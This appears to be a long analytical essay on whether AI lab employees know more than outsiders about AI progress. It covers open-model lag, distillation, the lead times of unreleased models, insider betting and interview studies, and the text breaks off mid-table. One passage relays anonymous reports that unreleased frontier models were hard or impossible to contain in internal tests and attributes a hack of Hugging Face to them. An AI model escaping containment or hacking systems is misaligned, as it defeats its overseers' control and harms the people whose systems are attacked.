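Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and counts an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of tasks they can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

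| What is compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Broad index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Undated | 4–6 months |
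| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Undated | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's four-month lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to beat the lab's model outright. Results probably differ between public and private benchmarks because developers of open-weight models train harder for the public ones, so I would put more weight on the longer figures. All of these figures also count from the day a lab released its model, and the lab's employees had it before then.

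Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short when the followers have much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the main Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A lag of a few months could therefore arise without a deep gap in knowledge.

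### What distillation hides

The lag is an imperfect measure of know-how because many followers train their models with help from other developers' models, using a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It competes with these companies and uses the allegation to argue for controls on chip exports, so it has reasons to make the copying sound important.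 In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a similar finding, after an investigation in which it consulted frontier AI developers.

People who build open models tend to think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of words), enough to improve a model meaningfully. But using them takes skill, because a stronger model's answers sometimes make the student model worse. Reinforcement learning also requires the student's own attempts at a problem, which a teacher's answers can't replace. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, a company that distils models itself, similarly describes the copied data as mostly a starting point.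 *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026, to have been trained on its answers.

These builders also have a stake, since they would like credit for their work. Epoch AI is less involved, and it tentatively guesses that distillation makes training several times cheaper, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

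Even on the more modest view, distillation makes the lag understate how far behind the followers are in know-how. A frontier model's answers reflect its developers' choices of data, tasks and rewards. A company that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of the choices without having to make them or know what they were. If the labs stopped selling access to their best models, the followers would have to work out more of these choices for themselves and would probably fall further behind. MiniMax evidently valued the access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

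A distilled model isn't necessarily weaker than its benchmark scores suggest. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models only appear comparable to the originals, on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

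### Rich companies that fell behind

The best evidence that know-how matters comes from companies that could afford plenty of chips. Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. It was 175 days behind the frontier at release by Raschka's measure, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta led open-weight AI in 2024, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and the company reportedly discussed abandoning the largest one.

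xAI is a more precise example, because Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of its model Grok 4. The estimate is more than seven times the one for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Both are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the comparison.

So compute isn't enough, and some companies use it much better than others. But DeepSeek and Moonshot use it well, and neither grew out of OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there, which limits how much know-how returning researchers could have brought to China. People can apparently develop much of the skill these companies have without working at a frontier lab.

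Hiring is still a quick way to get this know-how. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they never had to reconstruct that model from a paper. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and others have moved from Mistral to OpenAI. After Llama 4, Meta hired heavily for a new superintelligence laboratory. On April 7, 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the outcome was still unclear. The next day, Meta released its Muse Spark model, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. We would expect this if the new staff had brought the missing know-how. But they may also have brought other labs' secrets, and Meta was spending heavily on chips at the same time, so we can't tell from the recovery which of these made the difference.

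According to Epoch AI, the leading labs pay exorbitant amounts for the best researchers and often poach them from one another. High pay doesn't prove that these researchers know valuable secrets, because the labs could also be paying for talent or to keep someone away from a competitor. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. New researchers have had little time to absorb a lab's tacit knowledge, so at least at the junior level, the labs seem to be paying mainly for talent.

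### Building a model and knowing where AI is going

The companies that reproduced o1 showed that they could build a reasoning model once they knew it was possible. They did not have to predict that reasoning would be the next big advance, or when it would arrive. A company can be excellent at catching up while knowing only what the leading labs had built a few months earlier.

People who can build models disagree about whether the gap with frontier models is narrowing. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, but they studied only three eras and chose the benchmarks for each. Being able to train a model isn't enough to settle the question, because the answer also depends on chip exports and on which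 models the labs decide to sell.

Developers may not be able to predict their own results well. Mertens and colleagues found that, within a single company, some models turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as others, after adjusting for release date. Some models were probably built for other purposes, but the researchers also mention general uncertainty about how training will turn out.

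Someone who has never trained a model can make a reasonable forecast from public estimates of compute, since compute explained most of the progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues make such a forecast when they warn that progress may slow if compute stops growing so fast. A new method as important as reasoning models could make such a forecast wrong. A lab's employees would see the method's first results before outsiders did, even if they hadn't predicted it.

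## What employees see before the public does

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public did. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training to August 2022, after which staff tested the model and worked on its safeguards. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it ran on the older GPT-3.5, while some OpenAI employees already had a much better model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. According to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the technology, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

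Few other gaps have such clear dates, and the dates mark different events.

| Model | What employees had | What the public got | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A trained model, August 2022 | The model, March 14, 2023 | 7 months |
| o1 | A research project, by November 2023 | A preview version, September 12, 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An early version, February 24, 2026 | Test results, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
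| Models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 | Date unknown | The proofs, October and November 2026 | Unknown |

The ten-month gap for o1 starts from the earliest known date of Q*, the project behind it. Work on a project begins before the model is finished, so employees may have had a strong reasoning model for much less than ten months. Outsiders also had clues from OpenAI's papers and hiring, so employees' lead in knowledge was probably shorter than the gap.

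Outsiders could read about Anthropic's Mythos Preview soon after employees began using it, but most couldn't try it themselves. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, which it hadn't done for any earlier model. Six weeks later, in April, it published its test results in *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and outsiders could read that the model was very good at finding security flaws. But Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defending software against attack, and to some outside testers, including government organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

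Outsiders learned even less about the models behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In October an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic's unreleased Claude followed in November. Nobody outside the companies knows how long employees had been using these models. A smaller precedent came in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it was also holding back a model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading mathematics olympiad, and it planned to keep that model unreleased for months, as Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. In each case outsiders soon heard about the model's most impressive result but could not find out what the model was bad at.

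### An estimate of two and a half months

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated this advantage in months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He guessed that, for someone trying to make AI go well, joining a frontier lab and learning its private information would be as useful as knowing now everything they would otherwise know 2.5 months later. This was close to the median answer from the lab staff he had asked, though he said he would like someone to do a proper survey.

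Shlegeris is an unusually well-informed outsider. He frequently talks to lab researchers, and some of them tell him things that sound like leaks. A civil servant or an academic without those contacts would learn much more by joining a lab than he would.

He divides private information into three categories:

- **Safety work.** Shlegeris thinks this is where employees have the most important advantage. They know how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong and how the company fixes it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. They can also see how colleagues react to bad news about a model, which is hard to judge from outside even though it isn't secret.
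- **Capabilities.** Employees can use models, or hear about them, before the company announces them. Shlegeris cites GPT-4 and o1, but thinks that competition now forces companies to release models soon after testing them.
- **Algorithms and architecture.** He considers this the least important category. Even so, he mentions that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff probably also learned long before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains.

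This ranking makes sense for someone who works on safety, but it should probably be different for someone forecasting AI progress. Shlegeris says the Chinchilla laws would have helped to predict progress, and so would the result about reinforcement learning. The 2.5-month figure may therefore be too low for forecasters. It may also be too high for safety researchers, because one reader replied that labs already publish a fair amount about character training. Shlegeris reports that some employees had moderately changed their views on the risk because of what they learned inside, while others said it had made little difference.

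Labs have a financial reason to release models quickly. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay leaves the lab less time to recover that cost.

Employees don't learn everything, either. Apart from gossip, they get news of other companies when everyone else does. Companies also restrict information internally, so that one team doesn't know what another is doing. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. He has also heard that OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models quiet but wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it, in which case people at OpenAI didn't realise they held one of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

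Employees have also been surprised despite having inside information. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it. Some of their colleagues had been testing GPT-4 for months by then, so the company must have had information about what language models could do, but it failed to predict how the public would respond to a weaker one. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in late 2024, was also much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs.

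Shlegeris expected the advantage to shrink at first, as competition pushed companies to release models faster. But he thought it might become much larger if one company's models began to speed up its research. A company confident of its lead would have less reason to release anything, gossip might stop, and a two-month delay would cover far more progress than it does now. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a fuller version of Acharya and Delaney's argument, similarly warns that companies may never release some of their most important systems.

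### Running experiments and reading about them

The crystal ball measures only information, and one of Shlegeris's readers objected that this leaves out much of what employees gain. The reader borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning, where a system can learn from its own attempts ("on policy") or from a record of someone else's ("off policy"). The reader argued that you would learn less from access to every internal document than from running your own experiments or asking your own questions of the people who ran them.

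Physicists in Glasgow had Braginsky's book but only learned to measure a high quality factor (Q) by working next to someone who could. If AI research also requires skills that people can't learn from documents alone, a regulator who received all of a lab's documents would still know less than the staff. But the Glasgow group mainly learned how to do the experiment, and it's less clear that running experiments at an AI lab makes someone better at judging how fast the whole field is moving.

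Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that hands-on use can mislead people too. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's account of its first weeks with the model, when employees made several claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. The claims did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them. Although these employees had the newest model and every opportunity to test it, outsiders who heard their first impressions would have been less accurately informed than those who waited for the system card.

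Another reader replied to Shlegeris that people inside a lab may work on an idea for years before they know whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the reader considered them much better evidence than social media posts. Employees would then know early which ideas might lead to the next big advance, though not which one will work. By contrast, a different reader suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups.

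### What a few months are worth

The same lead time gives employees a larger advantage when AI is improving faster. Suppose a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, doubles every d months. Someone n months ahead then sees a level 2^(n/d) times the public one. If d is four, someone four months ahead sees twice the public level, and someone eight months ahead sees four times the public level.

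The true value of d depends on what you measure, so the table uses two assumed values, four months for fast progress and eight for slower progress. The last column compares each lead with a forecast three years ahead.

| Lead | If capability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 8 months | Share of a three-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Shlegeris's estimate) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 7% |
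| 7 months (GPT-4) | 3.4 times | 1.8 times | 19% |
| 10 months (o1) | 5.7 times | 2.4 times | 28% |
| 36 months (the forecast itself) | 512 times | 23 times | 100% |

A 5.7-fold lead is large for judging what AI can do today. But to forecast the next three years, even an employee with a ten-month lead has to predict the remaining 26 months the same way as everyone else, and one with a 2.5-month lead has to predict 33.5 months.

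A one-month error in the doubling time throws off a three-year forecast slightly more than not knowing about GPT-4 for seven months. If capability doubles every five months instead of every four, it grows 147-fold in three years instead of 512-fold, a 3.5-fold difference.

An outsider who knows the public trend, and knows that labs are usually a few months ahead of it, can also multiply the public level by 2^(n/d) to get a fair idea of what the labs have. Employees then have an advantage only to the extent that the hidden model is above or below the trend.

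In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a 2.5-month lead would be worth 5 points. Knowing about a gain of that size early would be very useful to an investor or a security team preparing for next month's release, but it would hardly change anyone's view of where AI is going.

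Some private information could change that view, though, because it bears on the doubling time. An employee who saw early that reasoning models worked had grounds to expect faster progress for years, which is far more useful to know than ten months of ordinary progress. Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research would be similarly useful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing, from AI companies' use of their own systems, that the systems had reached the level of team leads, made procurement decisions and moved significant amounts of money. Narayanan expects AI to change the world gradually, and he and two colleagues have argued against deferring to insiders. But he answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

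Labs do publish some evidence of this kind, such as OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents do, but outsiders have to take part of it on trust. Mythos was better than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted, and the company had to explain whether AI assistance was the reason. It said the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive. An Anthropic employee with the right access could check whether the explanation is true, which matters more for a three-year forecast than any benchmark score.

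### Two dozen anonymous sources

Shlegeris wrote his estimate soon after the Mythos system card came out. If Axios's sources were right that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models internally, his estimate was out of date by November 2026. According to Mills, the sources also said that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

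Shlegeris had predicted roughly this widening, but for a different reason. He expected a company to hold models back because it felt comfortably ahead. Mills's sources described two competing companies holding models back because they couldn't make them safe enough to release, which could happen even in a close race.

Mills's report is good evidence that many employees are alarmed and that the strongest models are not on sale. More than two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same internal debate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied it in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

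Mills's account is much weaker evidence of how far ahead those models are. "Far more powerful" is imprecise, and Mills gives no test scores or dates from which to work out a lead time. The two dozen sources may not be independent, since many of them may have seen the same demonstration or heard about it from the same colleagues. Some were outside the companies, and readers can't tell which statements came from people who had used the models. Employees who talk to journalists are also probably more worried than those who don't.

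The mathematical proofs fill part of this gap, because anyone with the training can check them, and they confirm that the unreleased models are exceptionally good at mathematics. Outsiders have less evidence for the claims about containment, although Mills also attributes the well-known hacking of the AI company Hugging Face to unreleased models. People at Anthropic overrated Mythos at first, so it would be reasonable to wait for test results before accepting employees' claims about the new models' general research ability.

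Nor does the report suggest that insiders foresee progress better than others, since the recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' own researchers.

### What came out in 2024

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter. The letter is a useful test of what insiders know, because the signers were trying to warn the public and had its attention. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reviewed their disclosures and found very little about AI itself.

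The letter was mainly about confidentiality agreements, which the signatories said prevented them from voicing their concerns. These included agreements not to criticise the company, which OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. The public had only recently learned of this from a report by Vox, after which OpenAI said it would remove some of the stricter terms. Knowing about these contracts was important, but it does not help anyone judge how fast AI is moving.

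Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AI that could do anything a human can. Readers could agree or disagree with this judgement without learning any new facts. His one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Somebody could investigate this claim, which was about a product the public already had.

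Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out on the same day as the letter and, at 165 pages, offered much more about the future of AI. Platformer's writer preferred it to the letter, but said that he had heard a lot of it before and that nobody could yet test its hypotheses. Aschenbrenner wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. So, by his own account, the best-known argument that a few hundred insiders could see what was coming relied on hardly any private information. Someone outside the labs might not have heard the gossip, but could have made most of the same case.

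It is hard to say whether the signatories knew more than they disclosed. They published the letter seven months after the earliest known date of Q* and three months before o1 came out, in the middle of the longest gap in the table above, but it didn't indicate that a new kind of model was coming. Some signatories may have known and felt bound by their agreements, or not wanted to help OpenAI's competitors. Others had left the company or worked on something else, and may have known no more about it than Shlegeris did. Because the letter contained so little information, outsiders who deferred to the signatories in 2024 were deferring mostly to opinions, though this doesn't show that there were no secrets.

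### Bets on release dates

Employees can also reveal what they know by betting on it. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi are websites where people bet on future events, including when AI models will be released. An employee who already knows a release date can easily profit by betting on it.

In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by December 13. Four of them made over $13,000 combined, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The article raises the possibility that the owners worked in the industry but doesn't establish it. With so many people betting, a few will look well informed afterwards by chance. However, OpenAI has dismissed one employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according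 to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired.

In the largest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges in May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. It said Spagnuolo had made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. But according to Allyn (2026) in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, the charges are about bets on Google's search trends, such as who would be the most-searched person of 2025, and not about AI. The charges have not been proven in court.

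If the suspicions are correct, some employees know release dates a few days or weeks ahead, which is unsurprising. Someone can know when a model will come out without knowing how good it is. Google said that Spagnuolo had found the search data with a tool available to all its employees, so he didn't need a senior position or any special skill to get it.

Private information of this sort doesn't stay private for long once someone bets on it. Allyn found that users of the chat service Discord had noticed AlphaRaccoon's large trades and were telling each other to check the account before betting. Most traders had given the singer D4vd almost no chance of being the most-searched person, but anyone who copied AlphaRaccoon's bet on him won without knowing the reason behind it.

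## Interviews with researchers inside and outside the labs

A lab employee and an academic may disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to secret models, and interviews can reveal those reasons. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes the most useful set of interviews for this purpose. In August and September 2025, Field asked 25 AI researchers whether AI would automate AI research and what would happen if it did.

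If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better systems, which would be better at the research. Some people expect this loop to produce an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster with little human involvement.

### Who took part

Field invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. The other five came from nonprofits and other companies. He looked for leading researchers with different views rather than a random sample, deliberately included contrarians, and ended each interview by asking who else might see things differently.

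Each interview had 14 core questions, including whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion and whether colleagues talked about one. Field then labelled recurring ideas in the anonymised transcripts, making up the labels as he went. He used an AI model to help sort participants into categories for his charts, prompting it to pull out the relevant quotations, assign a category and note whether the person had stated the view outright or only implied it. Nobody else labelled the transcripts independently, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed with him.

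### Where the groups differed

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least four academics must have shared this view. Seventeen researchers expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced systems increasingly to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, though, only ten expected companies to keep such models internal, while four expected a public release and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version.

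The groups differed more about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Of the 21 who clearly addressed this, 12 thought current trends would continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several thought AI would first need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or telling good ideas from bad ones.

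Participants' employers did not fully predict their views, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that current models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, yet expected AI systems to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within a year or two. Sixteen participants expressed some scepticism about the feedback loop. Only 14 people in the whole sample were outside the two frontier-lab groups, so at least two of the sceptics were current or former lab researchers.

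According to Field, the contested part of "recursive self-improvement" is the word "recursive". Nearly everyone accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but they disagreed about whether the gains would compound.

The four former employees had mixed views. They are a useful comparison group because they have worked at a frontier lab but are no longer surrounded by its staff. If the work itself had convinced people that the path was clear, most of them should still think so after leaving, whereas agreement that depended on being around believers should fade. Four people are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and they may not be typical of those who left. People have a reason to leave if they stop believing in a lab's goals, or if they believe in them and are frightened. Former employees may also have left before seeing whatever most recently convinced their old colleagues.

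### How each side explains the other

Lab researchers often attribute the gap to experience. One said that people inside remember the models from two and four years earlier and the objections people raised then, which "just turned out to be false". Participants at labs also said that believers tend to move there from academia. Field adds that the labs offer enormous salaries and research budgets.

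More sceptical participants said that the labs answer to investors, not academic reviewers, and so have a strong financial incentive to exaggerate what they can do.

Academics face pressure in the other direction. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another participant said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a third mentioned fear of losing funding. By contrast, all the participants at frontier labs said that their colleagues regularly discussed such scenarios and that managers encouraged this.

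An academic can say that lab researchers believe in fast progress because their companies hired believers, reward optimism and talk about such progress constantly. A lab researcher can reply that academics doubt it because they remember decades of broken promises and their field punishes anyone who sounds excited. Even if both were right about each other, we would learn nothing about whether AI research will be automated. But we should defer less to either group if its members would have held the same opinion whatever the evidence.

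Only the argument from experience gives outsiders a reason to defer to the labs, and it is weaker than it sounds. The models from two and four years earlier were mostly public by the time of the interviews, as were the objections to them, so an academic could check the same record. A fair count would also include the optimistic predictions that failed. Lab researchers may have private information from unpublished experiments in which other objections failed, but then the useful evidence would be the experiments, not the feeling of having been there.

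Academics' doubts probably don't come just from never having heard the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI professionals rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading, and their beliefs hardly changed. Working at a lab for two years might well change more minds than a short text, through either the evidence people see or the colleagues they work with.

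China offers a rough check on the argument from experience. A professor in China whom Field interviewed said that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared about making money from applications. Yet some of these companies build models only months behind the frontier. If building strong models were enough to convince people that an intelligence explosion could happen soon, their staff should be convinced. But this is one professor's impression, and Chinese developers had not seen the American labs' best internal models.

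The academic taboo seems to have weakened since the interviews. Field notes that ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) addressed the scenario directly. Its co-authors include the senior academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. We would expect academics to move towards the labs' view if the labs had seen something early, but they might also move because famous colleagues had made the subject respectable or because the public evidence had become much stronger.

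### How large the divide is

Comparing seven lab researchers with nine academics can show the reasons people give, but not how common each view is. About 86% of the people Field invited did not take part. Academics who found the question silly were probably among the least likely to accept, so he may have missed the strongest sceptics. But seeking out contrarians could have made the disagreement look sharper than it is.

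Larger surveys find less of a divide. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks a panel of experts for predictions about AI, compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. But just 20 of the 76 industry professionals worked at one of five leading AI companies, so averaging could have obscured a distinctive view among lab employees. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) recruited its industry group from the organisations behind frontier models, and still found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. However, that survey was mainly about the economy, where a lab employee has no obvious advantage. The divide that Field found may be real but largely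 limited to the question of whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

He also didn't design his interviews to find out who was right. Most questions were open-ended, and few answers included a date and an outcome precise enough to score.

### Disagreement within the labs

If working at a frontier lab taught people how fast AI research could go, lab researchers should roughly agree with one another. Jared Leibowich and two colleagues interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while the computing power for experiments would grow at its usual rate.

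The table shows how much faster each researcher thought AI would then progress. The brackets give the years of ordinary progress they were asked to imagine speeding up. The last two columns give the gain from removing all bugs from experiments, and from dividing staff and chips better between projects.

| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period | No bugs | Better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
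| 1 | 1.5 times (3 years) | 2–2.5 times (10 years) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times (5 years) | No estimate | 1.5–2 times | Similar to no bugs |
| 3 | No estimate | 20 times (60 years) | 2–5 times | 10–100 times |
| 4 | 10 times (3 years) | 2.5–3.3 times (10 years) | 2–5 times | Very little |
| 5 | 3 times (3 years) | 5–10 times (10 years) | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |

Researchers 4 and 5 both worked at a leading company, but they disagreed even about the direction of change. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that then slowed down, while Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow. They were disagreeing about the central question of an intelligence explosion, which is whether the gains fade or build on themselves.

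The wide range of estimates in the last two columns is more surprising. Nobody can have worked with 30 fast copies of themselves, but all five researchers had seen how much time their own projects lost to bugs and to waiting for chips. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between their projects, and one researcher counted much more than coding errors as bugs. Forethought warns that the five came from the interviewers' professional networks and best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. This makes the disagreement more striking, since people with similar expectations should disagree less.

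For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. The others were two open-source developers, two graduate students and someone at a start-up. Two of the eight expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. Two years later, agents do much of the engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two who predicted the most automation look closest to being right. Owen does not break the predictions down by employer, so we can't tell whether those two were insiders.

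His participants agreed much more about what the work involves. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could choose hypotheses or interpret results. Those who worked on large experiments described organising and monitoring them as a serious challenge, while those who worked on small ones barely mentioned it. One said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would leave out. We would expect insiders to have this practical knowledge, and it would help them say which parts of the job are hard, but the eight still disagreed about when AI would be able to do those parts.

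### Separating learning from selection

All three studies interviewed people only once, so their results can't show whether lab researchers expect fast progress because of what they learned at work or took the job because they already expected it (a selection effect).

A better study would interview people who had accepted a job at a frontier lab but not yet started, and then ask them the same questions one and two years later. It would also follow a comparison group over the same period, ideally people who had received similar offers and turned them down. Everyone's views change as new models come out, so the effect of joining is:

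effect of joining = change among those who joined − change in the comparison group

Suppose people about to join a lab put the chance of fully automated AI research by 2030 at 50%, and at 65% two years later, while the comparison group goes from 35% to 40%. The final gap is 25 percentage points, but 15 of them existed before anyone started work, so they reflect selection. The other 10 appeared afterwards.

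Those 10 points might come from private information, practical experience or pressure to agree with colleagues. Interviewing people again after they leave would help distinguish these, because the pressure should fade faster than the knowledge, although former employees who own shares still have a financial interest in the company. The study would have to follow leavers anyway, because if doubters quit and drop out of the sample, those who remain will seem to have grown more convinced even if nobody changed their mind.

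Asking people for forecasts with dates would distinguish learning from conformity more clearly. If people have learned something, their forecasts should become more accurate than the comparison group's, not just more like their colleagues', as we would expect from conformity alone.

Such a study would need far more than 25 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a scale of technological importance that goes up to ten, the experts' average rose by only 0.2, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Joining a lab could easily have an effect too small to detect in a group the size of Field's.

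Field recommends that the US government run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top AI companies, to give officials an account of progress that doesn't come from the companies' public statements. If the programme also interviewed researchers before they joined and after they left, it would collect most of the data for this test.

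## Forecasts by insiders and outsiders, checked against outcomes

If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they may have judged badly or just been unlucky. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and compare the averages. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

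Suppose a lab employee says there is an 80% chance that a model will pass a certain test this year, and an academic says 30%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Score if the model passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
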